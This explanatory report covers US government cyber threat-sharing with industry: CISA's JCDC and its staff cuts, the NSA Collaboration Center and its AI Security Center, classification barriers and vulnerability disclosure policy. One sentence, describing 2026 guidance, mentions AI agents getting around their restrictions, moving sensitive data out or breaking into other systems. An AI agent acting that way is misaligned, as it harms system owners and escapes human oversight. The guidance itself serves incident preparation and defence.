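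Romans replied that it had been difficult to draw on people from across CISA and other agencies, and that new ways of communicating took time to build. Easterly said that JCDC was reducing risk. She also said it was a lot to ask of companies, some of them competitors, to have their engineers take part when they were used to dealing with the government through lawyers and lobbyists. She conceded that the government hadn't always been responsive or useful to companies.

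Growth also made trust a problem. A company that posts in a channel open to every partner now has to trust 320 other organizations, up from eight when JCDC had nine companies. At a House hearing in March 2023, an industry witness warned that some members might share less about sensitive matters as JCDC grew, according to Nextgov's *Industry reps like CISA's public-private cybersecurity collaborative* (2023). The witness recommended dividing the membership into smaller groups, which CISA was already using for much of its work. Small groups protect trust but can leave the members outside them unsure why they joined.

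It was also unclear who could join and what members had to do to stay. In May 2024, Republican and Democratic cybersecurity leaders on the House Homeland Security Committee asked CISA for details and wrote that JCDC needed "clarity, structure, and governance", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Key House lawmakers seek information on Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative operations* (2024). One federal official told OODA Loop that JCDC's remit "is still not fully clear to me as a decision maker".

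CISA asked its advisory committee, whose members included executives and former officials, to study JCDC. The committee made three recommendations in June 2024, and Easterly (2024) accepted all three that October in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*.

| The committee's advice | CISA's reply |
|---|---|
| Spend each day on actual or possible attacks, and leave policy to others | JCDC had opened new channels for urgent incidents and started a monthly update for members |
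| Set clear rules for taking part within 60 days | JCDC was still studying how it chose members, and would finish within 60 days of accepting the advice |
| Keep a directory of what each member is good at, and test it in exercises at least twice a year | JCDC was building the directory and would test its coordination in an exercise on AI |

The second reply is the least satisfactory. The committee wanted the rules by early August, within 60 days of June 5, but CISA's answer on October 10 started a new 60-day period that ended in December. The study also considered grouping members by what they can see or do, such as security companies with a wide view of attacks, or specialists in industrial equipment. That could address both the unclear rules and the loss of trust, because a company would know why it was in a group and who else was in it.

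### How JCDC lost most of its contractors

JCDC had few federal employees and relied on contractors for much of its daily work. On July 25, 2025, its contract with the technology company ICF expired. People familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive anonymously that more than 100 ICF contractors had supported JCDC and only 10 remained. CISA could use emergency funding to keep those 10, two weeks at a time, until the end of September.

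JCDC shrank when a contract wasn't renewed in time, though no one had publicly decided to shrink it. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, required her office to approve almost every contract in the department, and CISA was waiting for it to approve a one-year extension. One person had heard that more than a thousand similar requests were also waiting. CISA said that it was "taking steps to avoid any operational impact", but it wouldn't say what those steps were.

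The contractors wrote memos, arranged meetings and kept JCDC in touch with more than 100 federal agencies. Much of what JCDC does beyond passing messages between members depends on this work. Someone has to notice that two companies are describing the same attack, bring their analysts together and find the right official to answer their questions. If nobody does, the Slack channels stay open but fewer tips get a reply. Members had already complained about unanswered tips when JCDC had its full staff.

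CISA as a whole was shrinking too. About 1,000 people, roughly a third of its workforce, had resigned or gone on administrative leave by June 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships*. They included 14 senior leaders, including the heads of several operational and regional divisions. Mark Montgomery, who directs a group that promotes cybersecurity reforms, said people had left at random. A company that had spent years getting to know a CISA official might have to start again with another, or find that nobody had taken over the job.

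### The partnerships in 2026

A former senior official said in Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*, published in January 2026, that the cuts had made it difficult to keep strong partnerships with companies. Another said that "with hundreds of less people, we are undoubtedly doing less". Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told Congress that CISA had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents in 2025 and assessed more than 30,000 incidents. It had also joined other organizations in issuing 39 advisories. CISA was still busy, but without comparable figures for earlier years, these don't show whether it was doing less.

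ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* reports that three election technology companies confirmed to the news site Votebeat that they had become more reluctant to share sensitive information with CISA. Some feared that someone might expose the product flaws they reported or use the information against them for political reasons, and new staff alone wouldn't remove that fear.

By late April, CISA's partnerships faced a standstill, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026). In May, companies launched their own Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, 2026). Congress gave JCDC's office a similar job in 2021, so at least some companies seem to think the government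 isn't doing it well enough. Although the alliance can bring companies together, it can't supply the intelligence that only government agencies have.

CISA says it wants to rebuild. In July the government launched ANCHOR-CI, which restored a formal setting for meetings with industry. In October CISA published a strategy that promises deeper partnerships by 2030, although the agency was still recovering from its staff cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). Nick Andersen, at least the third acting director since 2025, told CISA's leaders in a November 2 memo that leading national cyber defense was one of their three main priorities. Geller obtained the memo and reported on it in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (2026).

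It is less clear how large a role CISA will have in protecting AI. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when the White House set up a task force on AI security, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). An AI lab that wants to plan with the government for attacks on its systems may therefore have to work mainly with other agencies, even though Congress put the office for joint planning in CISA.

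## How the NSA works with companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

In its work with companies, the NSA draws on its own foreign intelligence, which CISA and the companies lack. In December 2020 it set up the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in a business park outside the fence of its Maryland headquarters, so that its analysts could discuss foreign hackers with companies directly.

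### Why a spy agency opened an unclassified building

The NSA can't see what foreign hackers are doing inside American networks. Rob Joyce, who then led the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, hoped companies would supply insights the agency couldn't get on its own, according to The Star's *NSA opens arms to private sector in hopes of curbing hacks* (2021).

The NSA used to pass most of its warnings to companies through other agencies. Morgan Adamski, the Center's chief until 2024, wanted its experts to talk to the companies' defenders in real time because "the conversation is really where the value is", according to SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos*. She called sharing without such a conversation a "black hole", MeriTalk reported. A company that receives only a server address can't ask how sure the NSA is or what else to search for.

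The building makes these conversations easier. Visitors don't pass a security checkpoint, and people who work there can bring their own phones, unlike at headquarters. A chat room connects them with analysts on the main campus, according to Tech Newsday's *U.S. National Security Agency Unveils Cybersecurity Center*, which summarizes a Reuters report.

The Center concentrates on the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military. The NSA already protects national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. Contractors design and build many of those systems, and they keep sensitive but unclassified military information on their own networks. The Defense Department, the NSA's parent agency, is also the federal agency responsible for helping this industry manage its risks. The NSA (2024) explained that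 a section of the 2019 defense authorization act and a 2020 delegation of authority from the department support the Center's two-way sharing with companies.

The defense industry is too large for the Center to work with every company. The NSA counted more than 100,000 suppliers in its 2024 review, while Adamski put the number above 300,000. Small businesses make up at least 70 percent of these suppliers. The Center therefore exchanges leads with large technology and security companies that can protect many other companies, and offers free services to contractors that can't defend themselves against a foreign government.

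### Exchanging leads with large companies

In early 2024, the Center had roughly 850 partners, about 100 of which were large businesses, such as cloud and internet providers. The NSA says its partnerships reach billions of devices through these businesses' products.

Adamski described how the NSA shares a lead:

1. Analysts choose the companies best placed to use it, based on what those companies can see and do and who their customers are.
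2. They pick out the details a defender can act on, and bring the information down to the lowest classification they can.
3. They send it through a "collaboration channel", which may connect the NSA with one company or with many companies in a sector. The Center uses whatever each company prefers, including Slack, Microsoft Teams and Amazon Chime.
4. The companies compare the lead with what they see on their own networks and report back, and the NSA combines their answers with its intelligence.

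Adamski said the NSA now takes minutes or hours to share information, down from weeks or months. This is the Center's own estimate, and it excludes the time a company takes to act on the information.

Companies also supply leads. In fiscal 2024, tips from several of them helped the NSA discover Chinese hackers scanning contractors' systems for a known flaw. The Center warned the contractors before anyone detected a break-in, according to the NSA's review of that year. Further work with companies revealed more of the servers and techniques the hackers were using.

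Companies and the NSA sign non-disclosure agreements, which limit what each can reveal about the exchange. But these agreements can't stop a company's customers from suing it, and a company that contacts the NSA before contacting CISA or its regulator generally isn't covered by the 2015 Act's liability protection.

### The Citrix flaw of 2022

The NSA seldom reveals which intercept started an investigation, because doing so could show its targets how it watches them. Its best documented case with companies began with a company's discovery rather than an intercept. The case involved an earlier Citrix flaw than the one JCDC members worked on in July 2023.

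A company working with the NSA detected Chinese state hackers attacking important defense contractors through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker hasn't yet repaired. The flaw was in two Citrix products that many contractors used to manage network traffic and give employees remote access. It let an attacker run software on the Citrix device without logging in.

The NSA immediately gave contractors technical indicators so they could search their own networks. Its service for scanning contractors' systems helped reveal that the campaign had targeted several contractors. NSA analysts worked with companies every day for two months to disrupt the campaign, according to the NSA's review of 2023.

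On December 13, 2022, Citrix released a patch for a flaw in its ADC and Gateway products that attackers were already exploiting. The NSA published an advisory that attributed the attacks to APT5, a suspected Chinese state group. TechTarget's *Citrix ADC and Gateway zero day under active exploitation* reports that Citrix gave very few technical details, to avoid helping other attackers. The NSA's advisory included indicators that any organization could use, thanked Citrix and other companies, and asked readers to send further discoveries to the Center. Foreign intelligence may have helped the NSA identify the group, but the agency hasn't explained how it did so.

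Independent researchers cited by the NSA found that the number of vulnerable servers in the United States and allied countries fell by almost 25 percent within days, which left about three quarters still vulnerable. This is one of the few results in the Center's record that outsiders measured. The Center can't take credit for the whole drop, because Citrix's own announcement would have led many customers to install the patch. The Center's clearer contribution was helping contractors look for intruders during the campaign.

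Volt Typhoon is a Chinese group that broke into American infrastructure and used the systems' own tools to hide. The credit for exposing it is hard to divide. In May 2023, Microsoft described the group as its own discovery, while the NSA says it identified the group together with companies. Fortune (2023) reported that the NSA and other agencies published a joint advisory separately from Microsoft's post. By then, the hackers had been active for about two years.

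Kristina Walter, who succeeded Adamski, later said that the hackers "really failed" to stay hidden in American networks, and credited companies, the FBI and the NSA, according to The Record. Walter was assessing a campaign the Center had helped to fight. Finding the group was a success, but it doesn't show that defenders have removed it from every network.

### Free services for small contractors

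Any company with a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or with access to the department's non-public information, can apply for the Center's free services. The company fills in a form, shows that it qualifies and signs an agreement.

The center's most widely described service filters web addresses. When an employee clicks a link, the computer looks up the numerical address behind the site's name. Before returning that address, the service checks the name against commercial lists of malicious sites and a list from the NSA. If the name is on a list, the service withholds the address and the computer doesn't connect. The NSA adds hundreds of indicators to its list each week, drawn from foreign intelligence, its own analysis, and tips from companies and other governments.

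| Service | What it does | What the NSA has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Web address filtering | Blocks connections to known malicious sites | 70 million lookups a day in May 2024 |
| Scanning of exposed systems | Lists a contractor's systems that anyone can reach from the internet, checks them for flaws and ranks the repairs | 1.3 million flaws flagged by 2023 |
| Threat reports | Gives contractors non-public intelligence and lets them question NSA analysts, including through a phone app | No separate results |
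| Automated penetration testing | Imitates an intruder inside the contractor's network to find flaws | More than 25,000 flaws found in a small pilot |

The scanning service can warn a contractor again long after the first scan. Each day the NSA checks whether foreign hackers have begun exploiting any publicly known flaws. If they have, it searches its list of contractors' systems and alerts the owners of any that may have the flaw. By 2023 the Center had sent more than 550 such notices to partners, and 80 percent received a response. A response might only be an acknowledgment, but the NSA describes a case where warnings led to repairs. It found known flaws at several shipping and airlift companies that serve the military, while hackers were trying to exploit them. The companies fixed the flaws within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in.

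The services suit companies with little time or expertise. The owner of one manufacturer with 8 to 32 employees told the NSA that connecting to the web filter took 15 minutes. The NSA chose this testimonial for its publicity, so it doesn't show how typical the experience is.

### What the Center's figures measure

Nearly all the figures come from the NSA or its officials.

| Time | Partners |
|---|---|
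| Start of the Center, 2020 | 1 |
| After one year | More than 100 |
| 2022 | About 250, calculated from the NSA's statement that the total tripled the next year |
| 2023 | More than 750 |
| Fiscal 2024 | More than 1,300 |
| Mid-2026 | 1,900 |

Accounts differ on how many partners the Center started with. ExecutiveGov reported that it began its first year with 10, but Adamski has also described growth from zero. The latest annual review listed in NSA's *Year in Review* covers 2024. The 2026 figure comes from a speech by Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, quoted in The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*.

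"Partner" can mean a cloud provider whose analysts talk to the NSA every day or, apparently, a small workshop that only uses the web filter. By the end of fiscal 2024, 1,000 companies had enrolled in the free services, so much of the growth in partners probably came from small contractors. Even if all 1,900 partners in 2026 were defense suppliers, they would be less than 2 percent of the industry's 100,000 companies.

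In fiscal 2024 the Center also counted about 35,000 "analytical exchanges" over more than 800 channels. That averages about 44 per channel, or less than one a week, though some channels are probably used every day and others hardly at all. An exchange could be a long technical discussion or a short message, so the total is weak evidence of how useful the conversations were.

The figures for the web filter are especially hard to interpret. In its 2023 review, the NSA says the service had made 10 billion blocks, but elsewhere in the review it gives 1 billion, and it also describes the 10 billion as suspicious domains "processed and/or blocked". In its first year, the service processed 3.8 billion lookups and blocked about 6.5 million, or roughly one in 585. At that rate, with 70 million lookups a day, 10 billion blocks would take more than 200 years. The share of lookups blocked may have risen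 a great deal, but the 10 billion may also include lookups that the service processed but did not block.

It is therefore unclear how much the NSA's own intelligence adds to the commercial lists. The agency attributes 20 million blocks to its indicators, which is 0.2 percent of 10 billion or 2 percent of 1 billion. Yet among more than 20 suppliers to American forces in Europe, NSA indicators accounted for 3.2 million of 3.4 million blocks, or about 94 percent. Foreign intelligence services may target those suppliers more heavily, or a few infected computers may have kept trying to reach the same sites, since each attempt can add another block. It would be much more useful to know how many contractors discovered an intruder through an NSA indicator and wouldn't have done so through a commercial list.

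### The AI Security Center

In September 2023 the NSA combined its scattered work on AI security in an AI Security Center inside the Collaboration Center. The new center aims to detect and counter foreign threats to AI that national security systems might use, build partnerships with the companies that supply that AI and the agencies that use it, and develop good practices and testing methods.

The AI Security Center's focus is narrower than AI security in general. An AI lab that sells a model to the military clearly falls within it, and a Defense Department contract would also make the lab eligible for the Collaboration Center's free services. A lab without government customers fits less clearly, although the AI Security Center also works with American companies to understand how foreign governments threaten their intellectual property.

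In April 2024 the AI Security Center led CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain in publishing its first guidance, on how to run AI systems that someone else developed. In October 2026 it joined CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others in publishing guidance on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions their users didn't intend. For example, an agent being tested might get around its restrictions, move sensitive data out of a system or break into another one. The guidance gives ten practices for preparing for and responding to such incidents (NSA, 2026).

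By then the NSA was calling it the Super Intelligence Security Center. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, though some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The NSA's website still listed the renamed center under the Collaboration Center in October.

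That position may not last. In September 2026 the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, began replacing the agency's directorates with five "mission centers", including one for cybersecurity and one for AI. Matishak (2026) writes in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that it was unclear what would happen to the Collaboration Center. The AI Security Center could reasonably belong to either the cybersecurity or the AI mission center. Moving it to the AI mission center would bring it closer to the agency's AI experts but further from the staff who already know the companies.

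The reorganization follows other disruption. Thousands of career staff left the NSA after the Trump administration pressed it to shrink, and in 2026 Bruce Jones became the Collaboration Center's third chief in about two years. Turner nevertheless said both centers were at the forefront of the NSA's work. The AI mission is also growing. A White House order gives the NSA a part in classified tests of how well AI models can hack.

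### How it differs from JCDC and the Cyber Crime Center program

The Collaboration Center and JCDC both connect companies' analysts with the government, sometimes on the same messaging services. The Defense Department also runs an older program for contractors through its Cyber Crime Center (DC3).

| | Collaboration Center | JCDC | Cyber Crime Center program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | NSA | CISA | Defense Department |
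| Main purpose | Protect national security systems and defense contractors from foreign hackers | Plan for attacks on critical infrastructure and respond to them | Exchange threat information with contractors and analyze their incident reports |
| Who takes part | Defense contractors, and large technology and security companies | Infrastructure operators and others with useful expertise | Contractors whose systems handle sensitive unclassified military information |
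| Size | 1,900 partners in 2026 | 321 partners in May 2024 | More than 1,200 companies in 2026 |
| Access to intelligence | The NSA's own foreign intelligence, once analysts have made it safe to share | Whatever members and other agencies, including the NSA, contribute | Information from across the government, and contractors' own reports |

The Collaboration Center can get intelligence to companies most directly, because the analysts who hold it also work for the NSA. CISA, however, can bring a much wider range of industries into a plan. A hospital without a defense contract, for example, would normally turn to CISA.

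Joining the Cyber Crime Center (DC3) program is voluntary. According to DC3, members get threat intelligence, security services and round-the-clock help reporting and analyzing incidents. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reports that the program began admitting contractors again in May 2026 after a brief pause. In January 2024, the program sent members indicators linked to Volt Typhoon a day before details of the relevant flaw became widely available.

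These contractors must report serious incidents whether or not they join. A standard clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires a contractor to report a cyber incident to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering it, if the incident affects protected military information or the system that holds it. The contractor must also preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and send any malware it isolates to the Cyber Crime Center. The report must go through the department's own website, so describing the incident to an NSA analyst on Slack doesn't satisfy the clause.

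A contractor can ask the Collaboration Center for help identifying an intruder, have the Cyber Crime Center's analysts examine the malware, and still have to file the formal report. The report gives the Defense Department information that a voluntary exchange might miss. But a company with 20 employees then has to deal with two overlapping programs during an attack.

### The objection to an intelligence agency as partner

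The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and unrepaired flaws help it do so. When the agency merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016, privacy and civil liberties groups argued that defenders who worked so closely with spies might help put back doors into commercial products, according to MeriTalk's *The Situation Report*. A company could also worry that if it told the NSA about a flaw, the agency would use the flaw against a foreign target before helping to repair it.

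NSA officials answered that defenders need the intelligence mission because identifying an attacker is very hard without it. They pointed to the agency's long cooperation with Microsoft and the developers of Linux, a widely used free operating system. Curtis Dukes, who led the defensive branch, promised that "the mission will continue", according to CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*. Three years later, the agency created the Cybersecurity Directorate, in part to revive what it called its "white hat mission", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NSA to Launch Cybersecurity Directorate in October*.

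The Collaboration Center's record partly supports the NSA's answer. In its first year, the Center disclosed five critical flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers so that Microsoft could fix them, and the NSA says it has continued to report zero-days to software makers. These disclosures show that the agency gives up some flaws it could have exploited, but companies have no way to check how many it keeps.

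Through the web filter, the NSA receives data on the site names that contractors' computers look up, and analyzes it to learn how foreign hackers are targeting the industry. The agency normally couldn't watch that traffic, but the companies agree to share it, which gives the NSA a useful view of attacks inside the United States. The same data can also reveal which websites employees visit, and they may not know that their employer has agreed to share it.

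A company that distrusts the NSA can buy a commercial filter and share its discoveries with CISA instead. That would keep its employees' lookups out of the Collaboration Center, but the NSA can still receive indicators that companies send to CISA.

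## How classification and mistrust limit sharing

NSA analysts have to remove the most sensitive details from a lead before they can give it to a company, and those may be the details the company most needs. Companies also withhold information from the government, often because they don't trust what will happen to it.

### Why an internet address can be secret

An agency may classify an internet address because of how it found the address, even though anyone who receives traffic from that address can see it.

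Suppose the NSA is reading a foreign hacking group's messages and learns that the group has rented a server to attack American banks next week. The group hasn't used the server yet, so only its members should know the address. If banks start blocking it now, the group may realize that someone is reading its messages and find another way to communicate. The group could replace the server in a day or two, but the NSA would lose a source that might have revealed many later attacks.

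Once the attack begins, the address appears in the banks' own logs. The NSA can then release it with less risk, because the group can't easily tell who reported it. The address is therefore hardest to share before the attack, when it would help most.

Secrecy can also keep a warning from the company it concerns. Intelligence reports may hide the names of American people and companies, and an agency that wants a name has to follow a special procedure to get it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) that Transportation Security Administration officials had difficulty learning which transport companies hackers had targeted. Without the names, the officials couldn't warn those companies.

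### How secret information reaches a company

A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. To share it with a company, agencies can either have its employees meet these conditions or produce an unclassified version.

| Method | How it works | Main delay | What the company loses |
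|---|---|---|---|
| Tearline | An analyst writes a version of the report without sources and methods | Writing and approving the new version | Reasons to believe the warning |
| Declassification | An official decides that the information no longer needs to be secret | Review, sometimes by several agencies | Often the context |
| One-time read-in | An agency shows a particular secret to someone without a regular clearance | A shortened background check | Later updates |
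| Clearance | An agency approves an employee to see secrets regularly | A full background check, which can take months | Help from colleagues without clearances |
| Secure room | Cleared people read or discuss secrets in a protected place | Traveling there | Use of phones and the company's own security tools |

Suppose the NSA's original report describes an intercepted message that names the server, the attack date and the remote-access software the hackers plan to exploit. A tearline might say only that the server's address may be linked to attacks on banks. The bank can block the address, but it can't tell that this warning is more reliable and urgent than hundreds of others it received that week.

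One Treasury office rewrites intelligence for banks in unclassified form, and the department's intelligence office checks the result before it goes out. According to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, the Treasury's main security center told auditors that the information the department received from other agencies was typically classified, which made it much less useful, and that declassified items often arrived without context.

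The FBI sometimes gives company employees short-term access to secrets after a shortened background check. In 2024, it also began processing 19 regular clearances for sharing threat information with companies, but seven of the background investigations were still unfinished when the inspectors general reviewed the figures in 2025.

The Department of Homeland Security approved 236 new clearances for its private partners in 2021, 506 in 2022, 256 in 2023 and 396 in 2024. The 2023 and 2024 approvals together average about 41 for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. More people than this hold clearances, since some were approved earlier, but most companies probably still have nobody who can attend a classified briefing.

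### Why a cleared employee may be unable to act

Suppose the bank's security chief has a clearance. She drives to a government building, leaves her phone outside a secure room and reads the address of the rented server. Back at the bank, she can't enter the address in the firewall, because the firewall isn't approved for classified information. The engineer who manages it has no clearance, so she can't tell him what to block. Even searching old logs for the address would put it into an unclassified system.

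She can ask the agency for a tearline and wait. She can also act on the briefing's general point if she can do so without revealing why, for example by having her staff repair the remote-access software sooner. A classified briefing can therefore help a company set priorities even when nobody there can use the technical details.

Federal agencies have the same problem. The Commerce and Justice Departments told the inspectors general that they couldn't use indicators from classified sources to protect unclassified systems, because they had no way to transfer them.

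CISA tried to solve this by letting machines use classified indicators that a company's staff might never see. Its Enhanced Cybersecurity Services compared activity on companies' networks with both classified and unclassified indicators. Only about 15 organizations were taking part in October 2022, according to GAO. CISA closed the service in December 2023, along with a similar system that protected civilian federal agencies, and shared no classified indicators in 2024. It had concluded that any successes from using classified indicators did not justify the technology and staff required.

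A service with 15 users can't show much about how useful secret indicators are to companies in general. The federal system was a larger test, but the inspectors general don't say how many attacks it stopped that unclassified indicators would have missed. CISA still holds monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies.

Removing classified details doesn't always make information easy to share, because agencies also restrict some unclassified material, such as documents marked "For Official Use Only". An industry council told GAO that American infrastructure companies with operations abroad can't always get this material, even when it is relevant to them.

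### What auditors have found since 2010

Companies complained about these problems long before the 2015 Act. In a GAO survey of 56 industry representatives, only 27 percent said the government gave them timely, usable threat information to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). They also lacked security clearances, a secure way to exchange classified information, and a single place in government for help.

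For its 2023 review, GAO interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, including two ISACs and four industry councils. It reported the six barriers that at least a third of them mentioned.

| Barrier | Federal agencies, out of 14 | Other bodies, out of 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 | 13 |
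| Information arrives late | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Companies share too little voluntarily | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Information isn't specific enough to act on | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Weak relationships | 6 | 2 | 8 |

GAO asked open-ended questions, so an organization that didn't mention a barrier may still have faced it. The counts show which problems came to mind most often, but not how much damage each one did.

One industry council said the FBI waited until March 2022 to tell it about October 2021 attacks on election officials. By then, any addresses the hackers had used could easily have been out of date. GAO doesn't say whether classification caused the delay.

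In one of its two recommendations, GAO asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, to measure the results of eight information-sharing projects. The office agreed that such measures were missing but disagreed with the recommendation. In December 2024, it said it intended to add them to its next plan. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

GAO also asked CISA to study whether the government had the right mix of sharing methods and whether it should close any. CISA agreed, and by September 2025 it had given GAO documents about its classified briefings and additional unclassified ones, but no evidence that it had compared these briefings with the other methods. GAO considers the recommendation partly addressed.

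Inspectors general have reported on the 2015 Act since 2017. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) credits the Act with improving sharing, but says the inspectors general found long-standing barriers from 2016 through 2022. The inspectors general's latest report, from December 2025, finds that sharing improved again in 2023 and 2024, though all seven offices that took part still described barriers. The report makes no recommendations.

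Some barriers to sharing would remain even if more employees had security clearances. One part of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act on a warning, and the Energy Department reported that companies were tired of receiving so many poorly described indicators.

### Why companies worry about who will see a report

A company that reports an attack may worry about who else will see the report. Mary Alexander Myers, a lawyer at Jones Day, says in Global Finance's *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline* (2026) that companies should expect regulators, insurers and opponents in lawsuits to be able to obtain what they share.

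The 2015 Act's limits on regulators reduce this risk, but they don't apply to private insurers. Customers can still sue over the breach itself, and their lawyers can ask a court to order the company to hand over its records of the attack.

Some of the fear may come from misunderstanding. The Justice Department told the inspectors general that some companies think cooperating with law enforcement could harm their business or cause trouble with regulators. GAO cites the inspectors general's 2021 finding that companies don't understand how agencies use and protect what they receive. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall any criminal case that used information shared under the Act as evidence, although the department doesn't count such cases.

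Legal caution can also lead companies to report to the wrong agency. Health department officials told GAO that the Act's liability protection encourages companies to report to the Department of Homeland Security rather than to the agency responsible for their sector. The Act makes an exception for reports to a company's own federal regulator, but a hospital's lawyers may still prefer to report to Homeland Security. The same officials said that CISA and the FBI could take weeks to tell them about an incident in their sector.

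### Why each side thinks it gives more

In GAO's 2023 interviews, nine federal agencies complained that companies shared too little. None of the seven other bodies made that complaint, but four of them said the government's information wasn't specific enough. Both complaints can be right. CISA told GAO that it received very few voluntary incident reports. According to the inspectors general, federal agencies remained reluctant to share with the public through AIS, and some preferred to share only with each other.

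Secrecy makes this worse because it can stop an agency from answering a tip. Suppose the bank reports the rented server, and the NSA already knows about it from intercepted messages. Confirming this would reveal that the NSA is watching the group, so it may say nothing, and the bank can't tell whether its report helped. Secrecy may explain some of the unanswered tips that JCDC's members complained about.

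An agency could partly solve this without revealing secrets. It could tell the bank that it had received the report, whether it needed more detail, and whether it later used the report in a public warning. That would give the bank some reason to report again.

### Large companies get more access

The government has good reasons to talk to large companies first. These companies can pass protection on to their customers, as the Collaboration Center's larger partners do, and they have staff to attend briefings and answer an agency's questions.

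This leaves gaps where small companies run their own equipment. A body representing one sector told GAO that its companies often have only 10 to 15 employees and few or no cybersecurity specialists. The Energy Department offers a program that detects attacks on energy companies' networks. More than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas operators could join, but only 68, about 2 percent, had done so by June 2022. An energy industry representative said smaller operators couldn't afford to make good use of such programs.

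CISA has sometimes warned small organizations in time. A security executive quoted in Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats* said that when ransomware groups were exploiting flaws in VMware Horizon, a remote-desktop program, CISA alerted exposed organizations hours before the attackers began targeting them. The organizations needed to know only that they were exposed and what to do, so CISA could help them without giving anyone a security clearance.

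An ISAC can do some of this work for its members, but executives told Axios that these centers don't usually provide hands-on help such as incident response. A small utility may therefore receive the same warning as a large one but have nobody to act on it.

### Trust that leaves with an official

Twenty of the 21 organizations GAO interviewed said strong relationships helped them share threat information. Treasury officials, for example, said they worked well with the financial sector's ISAC and industry council but found it hard to build close relationships with every company in the sector.

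Personal trust helps because a written agreement can't cover every judgment. A bank's analyst who wouldn't put an early suspicion in a formal report might still mention it to an official who has kept the bank's name private before. If the official knows from experience that her suspicions are usually right, the official may start investigating before she has proof.

When the official leaves, the replacement gets the contact list but not that experience. CISA's staff losses had this effect on small organizations, according to Tony Monell, an executive at the security company Black Kite. "That institutional knowledge leaves," he told Axios, adding that replacing the person takes a lot of work. Monell's company sells to the public sector, but his account matches what the bodies in GAO's review said about relationships. An agency could reduce the damage by giving each company at least two contacts,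 so one departure doesn't end the relationship.

### How agencies decide whether to reveal a software flaw

When the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, its offensive and defensive roles conflict. The NSA can tell the software's maker, which can then protect every user, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

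The process works roughly as follows, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to the secretariat that runs the process, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
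3. The agencies try to agree. If they can't, the members of a review board vote.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at it again each year.
5. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting a flaw it has kept, the board has one business day to reconsider.

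The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only certain organizations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw. Companies and the public have no vote. The board's members come from agencies that attack networks and agencies that defend them, including the CIA, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security.

This review does not cover flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement or that a foreign government supplied under a similar understanding. Agencies must still tell the board how many flaws they have excluded.

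The government created the process in 2010, but most agencies ignored it at first. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, said that only the NSA was reviewing flaws before 2014, and that it did so internally. The current policy, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. Because this is a policy rather than a law, a president can change it without Congress, although the administration must notify the intelligence committees.

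### The case for keeping some flaws

A secret flaw can give an agency access to a foreign network that it couldn't otherwise enter. Disclosing the flaw would eventually end that access, because the repair would reach the foreign network as well as American companies. Intelligence from the network could also reveal attacks that the agency can then help companies stop. Foreign governments keep flaws for their own use too, and they won't stop just because the United States does.

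The harm from keeping a flaw secret depends on how likely someone else is to find it. Zero Day describes a 2017 study by the research organization RAND of one set of flaws that a private seller had made available to the US government. They generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them to the software's maker or the maker removed them by accident. If other hackers rarely find the same flaws, keeping one secret does little harm to American companies. But the study's figure wouldn't reflect cases where a foreign agency found the same flaw and also kept it secret.

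### The case for disclosing more

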